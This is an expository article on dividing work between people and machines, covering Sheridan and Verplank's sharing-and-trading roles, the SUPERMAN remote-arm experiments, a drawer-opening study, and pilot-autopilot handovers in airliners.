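# Sharing and trading tasks between people and machines: Sheridan and Verplank's four roles for automation

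## The 1978 scheme: two ways to divide a task and four roles for the computer

Function allocation is the part of engineering design that decides which parts of a job people will do and which parts machines will do. The question comes up wherever a machine can do some of the work but people don't trust it with all of it, as in cockpits, cars, hospitals and, lately, offices. Much of the vocabulary comes from two engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, distinguished between sharing a task, where the person and the computer work on it at the same time, and trading it, where each has it at different times. A computer that shares a task either extends what the person can do or relieves the person of effort. A computer that takes over a task in trade either backs the person up or replaces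 the person. Sheridan and Verplank were writing about underwater robots, but their terms also apply to a car's cruise control or a program that writes software while its user is away.

### Why undersea robots raised the question

Thomas Sheridan was an MIT professor with a background in both engineering and psychology, a combination that MIT News' *Sheridan appointed to Ford Professorship* called unusual. William Verplank earned a doctorate in mechanical engineering at MIT. He then spent eight years at Xerox testing and refining the now-familiar mouse-driven "desktop", according to the Interaction Design Association's talk announcement *Opening Keynote* (2011). Their 188-page report reviewed what engineers knew about teleoperators, which are machines with their own sensors and motors that a person controls from a distance. It dealt mainly with vehicles that search for, handle and recover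 objects on the seabed.

Divers were reaching the limits of depth and skill, and pushing past those limits led to deaths and required a great deal of support equipment. Remote arms could go deeper, but they were slower and clumsier than human hands, and their cameras showed the operator little in murky water. Fixed automation could handle undersea jobs that were the same every time, but many jobs varied. A fully autonomous robot would have solved the problem, but Sheridan and Verplank conceded, in a passage quoted in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011), that neither such devices nor the understanding needed to build them yet existed. They therefore proposed giving the remote arm some help from a computer and leaving the planning and harder decisions to the person. As computers improved, they wrote, they would take over some human functions and put more demand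 on others, so that "the need for improved man-computer interaction will increase, not diminish".

Communication delays made matters worse, because a vehicle without a cable has to exchange signals with the surface by sound. Verplank calculated the resulting delay for the operator in *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles*. At about 5,000 feet, a signal takes one second each way. A coarse television picture of 80,000 bits, sent over a channel that carries 10,000 bits a second, takes another eight seconds. At least ten seconds therefore pass between the camera taking a picture and the vehicle receiving a command based on it, and in the meantime the vehicle has moved.

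Verplank simulated these conditions on a computer, with two straight ridges on a random seabed as the course to follow. With only the delayed pictures, the operator had to move very slowly to keep track of a ridge, and half the course took about five minutes and 40 pictures. Verplank then added a "predictor", a symbol drawn over the delayed picture that responded immediately to the operator's commands and showed where the vehicle should be by then. With it, the operator finished the whole course in three minutes and 23 pictures. Verplank acknowledged that these were preliminary results from a single set of delays and a very simple model of the vehicle. Still, they show why the division of work was a practical matter in 1978. Neither the person nor the computer could do the job unaided, so somebody had to decide what each would contribute.

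### From who does what to who does what and when

Engineers already had a method for deciding how to divide tasks. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a list of what people and machines each do better, which engineers later nicknamed MABA-MABA ("men are better at, machines are better at"). Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, reprints it in full. According to the list, people are better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgment. Machines are better at responding quickly, applying great force smoothly, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it completely, reasoning deductively and computing, and doing many things at once. The list compared people with the machines of its day, and several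 entries on the human side are now out of date.

Inagaki, a Japanese specialist in human-machine systems, objects less to the entries than to how designers use them. They ask who is better at each function and assign it to that party permanently. Two other traditional methods also make permanent assignments. In one, designers automate everything that technology can automate and leave people the rest. In the other, they automate whatever is cheaper to automate. All three methods settle *who does what*, but none allows for a person who is better at the job in the morning and worn out by the evening, or who is good at it until time runs short. Inagaki proposes asking *who does what and when*. Airline pilots already work this way. They may steer by hand during take-off, give the navigation to the autopilot while cruising and take some of it back to land.

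Sheridan came to a similar view of the list. In a later book that Inagaki quotes, he wanted to keep the facts about what people and machines each do well but stop treating the two as competitors, because they complement each other.

A Fitts-style allocation assigns each function permanently to either the person or the machine. The 1978 scheme relaxes both the permanence and the restriction to one of them. In trading, only one performs the function at a time, but they can hand it back and forth. In sharing, both work on it at the same time.

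### The definitions and the four roles

Sheridan and Verplank's report, as quoted in *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022), says that computer and human share control when they "are working on the same task at the same time". They trade control when they "work on the same task at different times". Both definitions contain the phrase "the same task", and most later arguments about what counts as sharing are about that phrase.

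A computer that shares a task can *extend* the person, raising performance beyond its normal level, or *relieve* the person, making the work easier. Inagaki's everyday example of extending is power steering, which adds force that the driver's arms could not supply. To relieve the driver, some cars detect the white lines on the road and apply a little torque to help the driver stay between them. The driver still steers, but with less effort. The two roles overlap, since power steering mostly saves effort in a small car but may be the only reason the driver of a heavy lorry can turn the wheel at a standstill.

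In trading, the computer can serve as *back-up*, taking over if the person fails. Automatic emergency braking does this when a driver has not reacted to an obstacle. The computer can also *replace* the person altogether, as a robot vacuum cleaner does.

The person has a separate set of roles. The person *plans*, for instance by looking something up in the computer's memory or testing an action on a model before trying it in the water. The person also *orders* the machine to act and *monitors* it, watching the displays and making adjustments. Finally, the person can *intervene* by taking direct manual control, which the scheme describes as the computer trading control back.

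Together these four human roles make up supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for a computer, watches it while it acts by itself for a while, and steps in when needed. Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018), in *A Topology of Shared Control Systems*, trace the idea to a 1967 article by Ferrell and Sheridan on controlling a remote robot. The robot needed only enough autonomy to reach some intermediate goals.

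The 1978 scheme therefore does include the person who watches a working machine in case it fails, but on the human side, under monitoring and intervening. In the computer's role called back-up, the person does the work and the computer waits to take over. The reverse, in which the computer does the task and a person stands by to take over, can be called *human back-up*. The distinction matters because human back-up became one of the most common arrangements in practice. Abbink and colleagues describe traded control as a widespread pattern in which trained operators serve as the back-up for the automation, with aviation as the best-known example. Someone who looked only at the computer's four roles would have to classify all of those systems as "replace" and would miss the operator standing by.

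The scheme was a thinking aid, and the MIT engineers admitted at the time that no quantitative theory corresponded to it. They had used it to sort out which kinds of computer help they might build into an experimental remote arm called SUPERMAN, and which kinds of command (typed symbols or movements of a stick) an operator might want for each. The four roles describe how a system divides the work, but judging whether the division is a good one requires evidence about the particular task.

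### The ten levels of automation

The same report contains a second scheme, a scale of ten levels of automation, which became much more famous. At level 1 the person does everything. From levels 2 to 4 the computer offers a full set of options, then a short list, then a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. From level 7 upwards it acts first. It always tells the person afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person. Sheridan later explained, in O'Reilly's *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, that the aim was to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not, and that the levels were never meant to guide design. The original was also more careful than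 the version in textbooks. Johnson and colleagues describe a three-page table with separate columns for what the human does and what the computer does, and a title that confined it to "a single elemental decisive step". The scale measures authority over that one step, including who proposes, who consents, who can refuse and who has to be told. The four roles don't cover this. A computer that replaces a person might ask permission before every action (level 5) or never report to anybody (level 10). The scale, however, cannot show whether the person and the computer work together or in turns. It also has no obvious room for a system in which both have a great deal of control, which is why Shneiderman (2020) replaced the single line with two separate dimensions, one for automation and one for human control.

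### Two later revisions of sharing

"Trading" still means roughly what it did in 1978, but "sharing" does not. The term "shared control" was rare for decades and then spread quickly. Abbink and colleagues found 348 publications containing it in one engineering database for 1966 to 1999, and 2,078 for 2000 to 2016. Many writers who used it gave no definition, and those who did disagreed. De Winter and colleagues complain that even specialists apply it to any imperfect automation in which a human still matters, including many systems that the person only watches, which are examples of trading.

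Inagaki's revision widens the term. He keeps extension and relief, but extension can now run in either direction. A pilot who adds force to the controls because the autopilot's manoeuvre is too weak is extending the computer. He also adds a third kind, *partitioning*, in which the person and the computer split a function into complementary parts and each handles one. His example is a driver who steers while the computer controls the speed. Partitioning has some precedent in Sheridan's own work. Abbink and colleagues cite an early definition in which a person shares control by supervising some variables and directly controlling others.

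Partitioning does not quite fit the 1978 wording. If one party only steers and the other only holds the speed, they are working on the same task only if the task is driving as a whole. Each part has only one party working on it.

Abbink and colleagues instead narrowed the term. On their definition, a human and a robot share control when they interact "congruently in a perception-action cycle" on a changing task that either could perform alone under ideal circumstances. A perception-action cycle is the continuous loop of sensing a situation, acting on it and sensing the result. "Congruently" mainly means that the two act at the same time, which by itself rules out trading. Under the accompanying guidelines, each party should also feel directly how the other is changing the outcome, without waiting to see what the vehicle does. Two people carrying a table have this kind of contact through the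 wood. Flemisch, Abbink and colleagues (2019) use this example in *Joining the blunt and the pointy end of the spear*, and add a third person who calls out "turn around". The caller is cooperating with the carriers but, in ordinary engineering usage, does not share control of the table.

The narrower definition excludes several kinds of system that the 1978 wording could be read to include. It excludes warning systems, because they help a person perceive but leave the person to act. For the same reason, it excludes systems that only give advice, and presumably Verplank's predictor symbol. It also excludes machines that do what a person could not do alone. For example, some military aircraft are so unstable that only a computer can make the constant fast corrections that keep them in the air. The pilot and computer work at the same time, but de Winter and colleagues argue that they work on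 different tasks, since the aircraft could not fly at all without the computer.

This last exclusion is hard to apply consistently. Abbink and colleagues still count exoskeletons and robotic prostheses as shared control, although these also take people past their physical limits. The difference has to rest on the phrase "under ideal circumstances". The user of a prosthesis is doing something that a human body can ordinarily do, whereas no pilot could react fast enough to stabilise the aircraft. This distinction is defensible, but it excludes part of the role that the 1978 report called extending, whose purpose was to help people do more than they could alone.

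The better definition depends on the use. The narrow one suits researchers who design steering wheels and robot arms, because it isolates the physical interaction they study. It fits office work badly, because a program that drafts a letter or proposes a diagnosis usually leaves the acting to a person, so very little of that work would count as shared. The 1978 wording, with partitioning added, applies to such work more easily, though it is somewhat vague about advice.

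### How to sort a real system

Because so much depends on what "the same task" means, an analysis of any real system should start by defining the task. Johnson and colleagues show how much this choice can affect the conclusion. Some of the driverless cars in a US military competition could follow a road but could not cope with traffic. They were fully autonomous if the task was to follow an empty road, but half-autonomous at best if it was to complete the whole course. Almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if the task is small enough. The layers that Flemisch and colleagues use for vehicles help to keep the size of the task consistent. *Control* covers keeping the vehicle stable and pointed the right way from second to second, *guidance* covers the next manoeuvre, and *navigation* covers the route. A driver who follows a route the computer chose shares the journey with it, by partitioning,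 but does all of the steering alone.

The next step is to choose the period over which to judge whether a task is shared or traded. A couple who take turns driving could seem to share the task over a whole day, even though only one of them is driving in any one minute. Too short a period can hide sharing, because a lane-keeping motor that pushes only when the car drifts will look idle for seconds at a time. The period should cover one unbroken piece of the work, long enough to show each party's normal contribution but short enough to exclude any handover.

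The person and the computer are sharing the task if both act on it within that stretch, and trading it if only one does and the other has it before or afterwards. Monitoring does not count as acting, even when it is tiring, because a person who only monitors has handed the task over. Advice is a doubtful case. Under the 1978 wording, a computer that makes proposals while the person works on the same problem can count as sharing the task, but Abbink and colleagues would not count this as sharing.

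The last question is who can start a handover (control passing from person to computer) or a handback (control returning to the person). Inagaki treats this as one of the most crucial questions in trading, since somebody has to decide when control moves and to whom, and letting the computer decide conflicts with the principle that the human keeps final authority. De Winter and colleagues list several possible triggers. The driver may press a button, or the computer may step in when there is no time to ask, as emergency braking does. A system may also switch control at a particular place on the map, or return the car to manual control because its sensors suggest that the driver is distracted. The answer helps distinguish the trading roles. A computer that can take over the task when the person fails is a back-up. One that receives the task from the person and keeps it has replaced the person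 for the time being. If the person must stay ready to take the task back at any moment, that person is a human back-up.

Ordinary cruise control, which holds a car at a speed the driver has chosen, is a good test of the scheme because its classification depends on the task being considered. A few minutes of motorway driving with the system on can serve as an example.

| Task | Who acts during those minutes | Result |
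| --- | --- | --- |
| Holding the speed | The computer | Trading: the driver held the speed before and will do so again |
| Driving the car | The driver steers, the computer holds the speed | Partitioning, a kind of sharing |
| Steering | The driver | Neither: the driver does it alone |

Inagaki uses the middle row when he calls this arrangement partitioning. De Winter and colleagues use the first row when they classify adaptive cruise control, which also keeps a safe distance from the car in front, as traded control of speed. They do not really disagree, because they are describing much the same car but classifying different tasks. Whichever task is chosen, the driver decides when ordinary cruise control starts and stops, switching it on and ending it with a button or a touch of the brake.

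With a different device, the driver and the machine share the task of holding the speed itself. Some experimental accelerator pedals push back against the driver's foot when the car gets too close to the one ahead. The driver can ease off or press through the resistance, so the foot and the pedal's motor together determine the speed at each moment.

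## Robot arms worked from a distance

SUPERMAN, the experimental arm for which Sheridan and Verplank classified the computer's possible roles, was working by 1979. Thurston Brooks, a master's student under Sheridan, built it from an existing pair of mechanical arms and a computer with 64 kilobytes of memory. Brooks and Sheridan's 1979 paper *Superman* described the system and compared doing a whole job by hand with trading part of it to the computer. Nearly forty years later, an experiment at Delft University of Technology directly compared trading with sharing.

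### How SUPERMAN worked

The operator held a *master arm*, and a second arm among the tools copied its movements. With force feedback, motors in the master arm pushed against the operator's hand whenever the working arm met resistance, so the operator could feel the contact. Without it, the working arm still copied every movement, but the operator could not feel the contact. Two cruder modes controlled the arm's speed instead of its position. One used a joystick, which moved the arm faster the further the operator pushed it. The other used a row of switches, one for each direction. Two hybrid modes made six in total.

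The computer had six states. In STANDBY the operator controlled the arm. DEFINE recorded a list of commands, EDIT changed the list and EXECUTE ran it. STOP halted the arm, and TAKEOVER handled interruptions by the operator while a program was running. To record a program, the operator moved the arm to each position in turn and pressed a button to store it. Other buttons added commands to grip with a certain force, move a set distance, test the resistance or jump to another line. The operator could save the finished list under a single button.

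A tool rack bolted to the vehicle never moves relative to the arm, so the computer could fetch a tool by repeating the stored positions exactly. For jobs where the target could be anywhere, such as a nut, the operator marked the program as "relative", and the computer shifted and rotated all the stored positions to fit wherever the hand was when the program started. The person still had to find the nut, because SUPERMAN's computer had no camera or touch sensors of its own and could only estimate forces from the load on the arm's joints.

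### Taking a nut off a bolt

Brooks's example program removes a nut and drops it in a box. A run goes as follows:

1. The operator steers the working arm to the nut, lines up the hand and presses the program's button. This is the handover.
2. The master arm locks in place, and the computer closes the gripper on the nut.
3. The computer turns the hand through half a turn and pulls it away from the bolt.
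4. If the resistance is above a set threshold, the nut is still on its thread. The computer moves the hand back in, lets go, returns to the starting angle and repeats steps 2 and 3.
5. If the resistance is below the threshold, the nut is free. The computer carries it over the edge of the box, opens the gripper and withdraws.
6. The computer moves the arm back to where the operator left it and returns control. This is the handback, and the master arm gives a small jerk to signal it.

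This is trading because from step 2 onwards the computer replaces the person, who becomes a back-up. The jerk at the end is deliberate. Brooks and Sheridan argued that an operator should hardly notice the interface while sharing control, but that a trade should be impossible to miss. They recommended signalling it by sight, sound and touch together.

### When the two arms no longer match

The last step of the program, which returns the working arm to its starting point, also brings it back into line with the master arm. The master stays locked while the computer works, so the two arms are in quite different positions by the time the nut is over the box. If the working arm started copying the master again from there, it would lurch across to match it.

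SUPERMAN let the operator interrupt the program and take over at any moment by pulling on the master arm. Taking over is easy with a joystick, because letting go means zero speed wherever the arm is. A master arm, however, may not match the working arm's position at that moment. Brooks and Sheridan considered having the master follow the working arm throughout the program, but they thought some of its movements were too complicated for a person to follow. Instead, they had the computer keep the mismatch that existed at takeover and then gradually remove it.

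Until the mismatch between the master hand and the working hand is corrected, a push in one direction can move the working arm in another. Brooks and Sheridan cite a test by the engineer Vertut in which operators coped when the master hand was turned 30 degrees relative to the working hand, but did badly beyond 45 degrees. Correcting the mismatch quickly moves the arm in ways the operator did not command, so SUPERMAN began slowly and let the operator speed up the correction by holding down a button.

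Brooks and Sheridan chose the starting rate by asking two people what felt right. The same two then watched the arm trace a path, took over when it entered a marked circle, and steered it around an imaginary wall. Both were about two seconds faster on average with the mismatched master arm than with the joystick, and they generally finished closer to the target. The result suggests that operators can tolerate a moderate mismatch, though two people are too few to be sure. For large mismatches, Brooks and Sheridan suggested using the joystick until the arms were roughly aligned.

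### The 1979 experiment

The main experiment used six tasks an undersea arm might have to do: fetching a tool from a rack, putting it back, removing a nut, sorting 13 blocks into two buckets by size, opening or closing a valve, and digging with a shovel. Operators did each task with four kinds of manual control (the master arm with force feedback, the master arm without it, the joystick and the switches) and saw the work through one or two television views. Brooks and Sheridan compared each kind of manual control with supervisory control, in which the operator used the same control to set up the task and then traded the rest to the computer.

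One of the seven operators, Brooks, had over 200 hours of practice. Four others had about 20 hours of training on average, and two had three hours. Only three people did each of the first four tasks, and only one did the valve and digging tasks. Each person repeated a task five times in each condition and was told to give speed and errors equal weight.

Brooks and Sheridan cut the full set of 1,120 runs to 680. For the nut and the valve, people only controlled the arm manually. Brooks and Sheridan calculated the supervisory times for these tasks by adding the time a person took to reach the nut or valve to the computer's fixed time for the rest. The times also leave out the work of recording the programs, which matters little for a daily job but could cancel the gain on a job done once.

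They concluded that supervisory control improved on every manual mode except the master arm with force feedback. This fairly summarizes the results for the two tool tasks and the nut task, but it fits the other three tasks less well. In sorting and digging, the master arm beat supervisory control even without force feedback. In the valve task with one camera view, supervisory control beat all four manual modes, including the master arm with force feedback. With two views, it improved only on the more cumbersome manual controls.

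Sorting and digging both involved many short trades. The operator gripped a block, pressed a button, waited for the computer to drop the block in a bucket and bring the arm back, then repeated this for the next block. Filling the bucket with soil took about nine rounds. Each trade saved the operator only a simple swing of the arm, which is easy with a master arm but slow with switches. That probably explains why the computer still helped operators who used the joystick or the switches.

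The computer's advantage was more consistent for errors, which included collisions, dropped objects and tools that the operator had not seated properly. Brooks and Sheridan's shorter account, *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, describes the master arm with force feedback as slightly faster than supervisory control but more prone to errors. Some of the differences were small, though, and Brooks and Sheridan ran no significance tests. Trading also introduced a new mistake. People sorting blocks in a hurry sometimes pressed the wrong button, and the computer put the block in the wrong bucket.

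The computer helped untrained operators more than trained ones. It may also have made the work less tiring for both groups. Operators doing the tasks by hand complained of fatigue and boredom and needed rests between runs, while those supervising the computer did one run after another without complaint. Brooks and Sheridan had not set out to measure this and noticed it only afterwards.

### Why the exception matters

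In 1979, the master arm with force feedback was the best manual control in the laboratory, and the computer saved little or no time compared with it. Much of the computer's advantage in the other comparisons therefore came from how poor the manual controls were. A designer who wants faster work can either hand more of the task to a computer or give the person better controls.

Brooks and Sheridan thought a computer could in principle be at least as fast as a human operator, because it could copy the operator's best movement. But in practice the computer spent time on calculations and followed rigid paths, while people adapted and blended their movements as they went.

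The laboratory conditions also favored manual control, because the picture was clear and continuous and the arm responded without delay. An undersea vehicle without a cable has neither benefit, and earlier experiments had found that a signal delay could make manual work take four times as long or more. A computer on the vehicle can respond to the resistance of a nut without waiting for a signal from the surface. Brooks and Sheridan predicted that supervisory control would have a larger advantage under those conditions, but they did not finish the equipment for delayed signals in time to test this. Their results are therefore a worst case for trading and do not establish how much it would have helped the vehicles that prompted the research. *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, a preliminary evaluation of another system that traded control, also found that tasks took less time than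 under manual control and that operators preferred the system.

### Opening a drawer with a wrong map

SUPERMAN's programs worked because the operator put the hand in the right place before the handover. A robot that moves to an object by itself relies on its estimate of where the object is, which can be wrong. Hofland (2018) tested what happens when the estimate is wrong in *Evaluating trading and sharing control for constraint motion tasks*. Twelve people aged 20 to 28, all new to the equipment, opened a drawer with a simulated care robot. They moved the robot's arm with a hand-held device that could also push back, and watched through two simulated cameras.

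Each person worked under three conditions, in random order. In the manual condition, they had no help. In the shared condition, the person and the computer pushed on the same control at once, which is called haptic shared control. The computer nudged the person's hand towards the path it had planned, gently enough for the person to overrule it. In the traded condition, the computer opened the drawer by itself unless the person pressed the space bar, which gave them full manual control for the rest of the attempt.

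In half of the shared and traded attempts, the computer's model of the drawer was exact. In the other half it was off by 4 centimetres in one direction, enough to make the gripper miss the handle or jam. Hofland expected trading to be faster with the exact model and sharing to be faster with the wrong one.

| Condition | Mean time | Peak force on approach | Time touching the tabletop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
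| Manual | 6.71 s | 61 N | 0.29 s |
| Shared, exact model | 4.78 s | 65 N | 0.18 s |
| Traded, exact model | 4.76 s | 20 N | 0.01 s |
| Shared, model off by 4 cm | 6.22 s | 64 N | 0.35 s |
| Traded, model off by 4 cm | 9.31 s | 63 N | 1.39 s |

The second prediction was correct. With the wrong model, trading took about three seconds longer than sharing, a statistically significant difference. The first prediction was wrong, because the two were equally fast with the exact model. Hofland attributes this to having slowed the computer down so that people could follow what it was doing and step in. Trading with the exact model produced about a third of the collision force that sharing did, and in 97% of those trading attempts the computer did the whole job alone.

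The last column helps explain the lost time. When the computer was wrong in the traded condition, the gripper pressed against the tabletop for well over a second, about four times as long as with sharing. People were slow to see that the gripper had jammed, partly because depth is hard to judge on a screen. In the shared condition, their hands were already on the control, and they were often correcting the path before the gripper hit anything. The computer's guidance was still partly useful, because it was wrong in only one direction.

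If the mean times stayed the same at other error rates, trading would be faster than manual work as long as the model was wrong in fewer than about 43% of attempts. Sharing would be faster than trading at almost any error rate. But sharing occupies a person throughout every attempt, while trading leaves them free whenever the computer gets it right, so someone looking after five robots might accept a slower recovery.

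*Haptic shared control improves hot cell remote handling despite controller inaccuracies*, a study of maintenance for the ITER fusion reactor, tested guidance that was off by 7.5 millimetres and found it still helped. But according to Hofland, earlier work in the nuclear sector found that guidance with large enough errors is worse than no guidance.

The test favored trading in some ways. Pressing the space bar froze the scene for a countdown, so people could prepare to take over without adding to their times, which Hofland measured without the countdown. They also watched closely, because they had nothing else to do and a fault occurred in half the attempts on average. Hofland expects takeovers to be slower when faults are rare, because people will pay less attention and start doing other things.

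## Airliners: pilots and autopilot take turns

Airline pilots trade control with a computer several times on every flight. Their automation rarely fails, unlike the automation in Hofland's experiment, but when it does, they may have to take over after hours of having little to do.

### One flight from take-off to landing

Inagaki follows two functions through a flight. Lateral navigation keeps the aircraft on its route over the ground, and vertical navigation manages its climb, cruising height and descent. A typical flight divides them like this:

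| Phase | Lateral navigation | Vertical navigation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take-off | Pilots | Pilots |
| Climb | Pilots | Automation |
| Cruise | Automation | Automation |
| Descent and landing | Pilots or automation | Pilots or automation |

Pilots and automation trade each function, passing control of it between them during the flight. During the climb, they also share the larger task of flying the aircraft by partitioning its functions between them.

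If designers had to assign both functions permanently, they would have four choices: automate neither, only the lateral one, only the vertical one, or both. Inagaki considers all four impractical. Pilots would have to steer through hours of cruise if they could never hand over control, and permanent automation would not work at airports that lacked the equipment it needed.

Inagaki gives an example of the second problem. A crew flying north has programmed an automatic landing on Runway 01. Strong winds from the south then force the air traffic controller to switch them to Runway 19, which has no equipment for automatic landings. The crew must fly past the airport, turn back over mountains and land by hand, at least ten minutes late, so they have to take over from the autopilot just when they are busiest.

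### Rules for triggering a handover

Any system that trades control needs rules for when control passes, to whom, and who decides. In the runway example, the pilots decided to take control because the automation could not do the job. Inagaki reserves the term *adaptive automation* for systems that reallocate functions by a set criterion to protect performance or keep the person's workload reasonable. The idea emerged in 1974 during a US Air Force project on cockpit automation, when researchers found that a pilot and a computer could choose sensible courses of action that conflicted.

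Inagaki sorts the rules for triggering a handover into three groups. *Critical-event* rules transfer control when a specified event occurs. The Aegis combat system on warships has a mode like this, where the ship's defences fire without an operator because an attack may leave too little time for a person to respond. In another mode, the computer prepares the weapon but a person has to press the fire button. Critical-event rules are the easiest to build, since the system only has to detect the event, but they don't adjust for how hard a particular operator is finding the work.

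*Measurement-based* rules respond to the operator's condition. A system might track heart rate, pupil size or performance, take over part of the work when the load gets too high, and return it when the load drops. These rules adapt to differences between people, but not everyone wants to wear sensors all day, and the sensors can react to trivial fluctuations. Performance may also have slipped already by the time the system detects a change.

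*Model-based* rules are meant to predict the problem. For instance, a program may compare a pilot's actions with known procedures to infer the pilot's intent, or estimate whether two tasks will compete for the same mental capacity. A good model of a person can trigger help before performance suffers, but such models are hard to build.

A rule that is too sensitive will pass control back and forth. Inagaki cites an experiment in which a tracking task switched between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. Very short cycles disrupted performance.

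Experiments on who should start the handover have had mixed results. In one that Inagaki reviews, people managed their other tasks more efficiently when they chose when to automate a tracking task. In others, leaving the choice to people worked less well when the workload jumped suddenly, and tired people were less likely to switch the automation on even when they were supposed to. The engineer William Rouse had pointed out the underlying difficulty in 1988, which is that someone with enough spare attention to instruct and monitor an aid could probably manage without it.

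### An engine failure during take-off

The usual view in aviation is that the pilot decides. *Design of human–machine interactions in light of domain-dependence of human-centered automation* (Inagaki, 2006) reproduces the principles that the researcher Charles Billings and the International Civil Aviation Organization set out in the late 1990s. Under these principles, "the human must be in command" because the human is ultimately responsible for safety. Inagaki tested this conclusion on one of the fastest decisions in flying.

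Before each take-off, the crew works out a speed called V1, which depends on the aircraft's weight, the runway and the conditions. If an engine fails below V1, the pilot should stop, because there is still enough runway. Above V1, the pilot should take off on the remaining power and return for an emergency landing. Near V1, the pilot has only a second or two to notice the alert, work out what has happened, decide and start to slow down. According to a US government analysis that Inagaki cites, crews wrongly trying to stop above V1 caused 58% of the accidents between 1959 and 1990 in which an aircraft ran off the runway after an abandoned take-off.

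In Inagaki's model, the engine sensor sometimes gives a false alert. The pilot may misjudge the situation or hesitate, since a burst tyre or a bird strike can feel like an engine failure. The loss from a wrong or late decision varies with the situation. Inagaki calculates the expected loss after an alert when the pilot has authority and compares it with the expected loss when the computer has authority.

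Who should decide depends on the speed. Far below V1, the pilot should decide. Very close to V1, the computer should decide if the pilot might hesitate over whether the alert is genuine. In between, it depends on the circumstances. Inagaki therefore concludes that designers should neither automate the decision completely nor always leave it to the pilot.

Some invented numbers show why. Suppose that the aircraft is almost at V1, and rate the harm of continuing on one engine at 5 and of stopping too late at 100. If one alert in ten makes the pilot hesitate and then stop too late, the expected harm with the pilot deciding is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 5, or 14.5. With a computer that always continued, it would be 5. At a much lower speed, a moment's hesitation does almost no harm because plenty of runway is left, and the pilot might use that moment to recognize a false alert.

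The model also revealed a flaw in the warning. "Engine failure" means the pilot should stop if the aircraft is below V1 but continue if it is above, so the pilot has to interpret the message at a critical moment. In a twin-engine aircraft simulator, Inagaki and two colleagues tested a display with a direct instruction to go or abort. It significantly reduced the number of runway overruns but did not eliminate them. No overruns occurred when the computer could also take over and continue the take-off once it was too late for the pilot to begin stopping before V1.

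The argument is strong for the narrow case it covers. The trade publication AIN (2015) reports a review of about 430 million take-offs between 1958 and 2003, of which crews abandoned 143,000. Ninety-seven of the abandoned take-offs ended in a fatal accident or serious damage, and only 21% of those 97 involved an engine failure. Pilots may also have information that engine sensors don't provide. The Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR describes a captain who had seen two buzzards over the runway just before a bird strike and believed that both engines were damaged. Whether or not that belief was correct, the captain faced a different decision from the one in Inagaki's model.

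NLR estimates that a long-haul pilot will abandon a take-off about once in 25 years. Pilots therefore get almost no real experience of the decision, which is an argument for automating it. But an airline would also have to wait a long time for evidence that a computer makes the decision better than pilots do.

Inagaki's result conflicts with the principle of human command less than it first appears to. Billings wrote in 1992 that automation should never assume command "except in pre-defined situations", and Inagaki complains that nobody had properly defined those situations. An imminent collision with the ground could be one such situation. Some combat aircraft have what the 1978 scheme calls a back-up, a computer that warns the pilot of the collision, pulls the aircraft up if the pilot does not respond, and returns control once the danger has passed.

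Sheridan came to agree that exceptions are necessary. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, argue that safety may require a machine to take authority without asking, although their mathematical analysis is of cars. They also question blaming operators, merely because they formally had authority, for an accident that happened too fast for them to prevent. Inagaki suggested in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (2005) that pilots could approve such takeovers in advance, which is one way to reconcile them with human command. But Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999), in *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, thought it far from obvious that people would accept a computer with this kind of authority.

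### What happens to the pilot who watches

For most of a flight the computer flies the plane, and the pilots are the back-up. The classic account of how this affects people is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. The paper is mainly about industrial plants but draws examples from the cockpit. Bainbridge observed that designers automate because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, including taking over when the automation fails.

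Bainbridge gave several reasons why people would be bad at taking over from automation. Physical skills fade without use, especially fine judgments of timing and of how hard to push. Rarely used knowledge becomes harder to recall. Yet something has usually gone wrong by the time a person takes over, so the operator needs more skill than usual.

The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the situation. Bainbridge noted that plant operators who controlled a process by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. An operator who has to take over immediately must act on much less information.

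According to the vigilance research that Bainbridge cites, even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Alarms help, but someone then has to notice when an alarm has stopped working. Bainbridge also warns that automation can hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control.

An incident in 1985 closely fits that warning. A Boeing 747 was cruising on autopilot at 41,000 feet near San Francisco when its rightmost engine failed. The autopilot lowered the left wing to counter the uneven thrust, while the pilots concentrated on their falling airspeed. When the captain disconnected the autopilot to fly by hand, that correction stopped. The aircraft rolled right and dived, and the captain regained control only at 9,500 feet. Inagaki uses the case to illustrate *loss of situation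 awareness*, which means no longer knowing what is happening to the aircraft.

Pilots can also lose track of which *mode*, or way of flying, the automation is using. In 1992 the crew of an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg intended to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. They had not switched the autopilot to the mode that accepts angles, so it treated their setting as 3,300 feet per minute. The aircraft descended much more steeply than they intended and hit a mountain.

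In 1994, the pilot of an Airbus A300 landing at Nagoya accidentally set the autopilot to abandon the landing and climb. The pilot knew about the mode but did not cancel it properly, and pushed the nose down while the autopilot trimmed it up. These opposing inputs grew until the aircraft stalled, meaning that its wings no longer produced enough lift, and crashed. The pilot and autopilot were meant to trade control, but both kept controlling the aircraft, so they ended up sharing control while working against each other.

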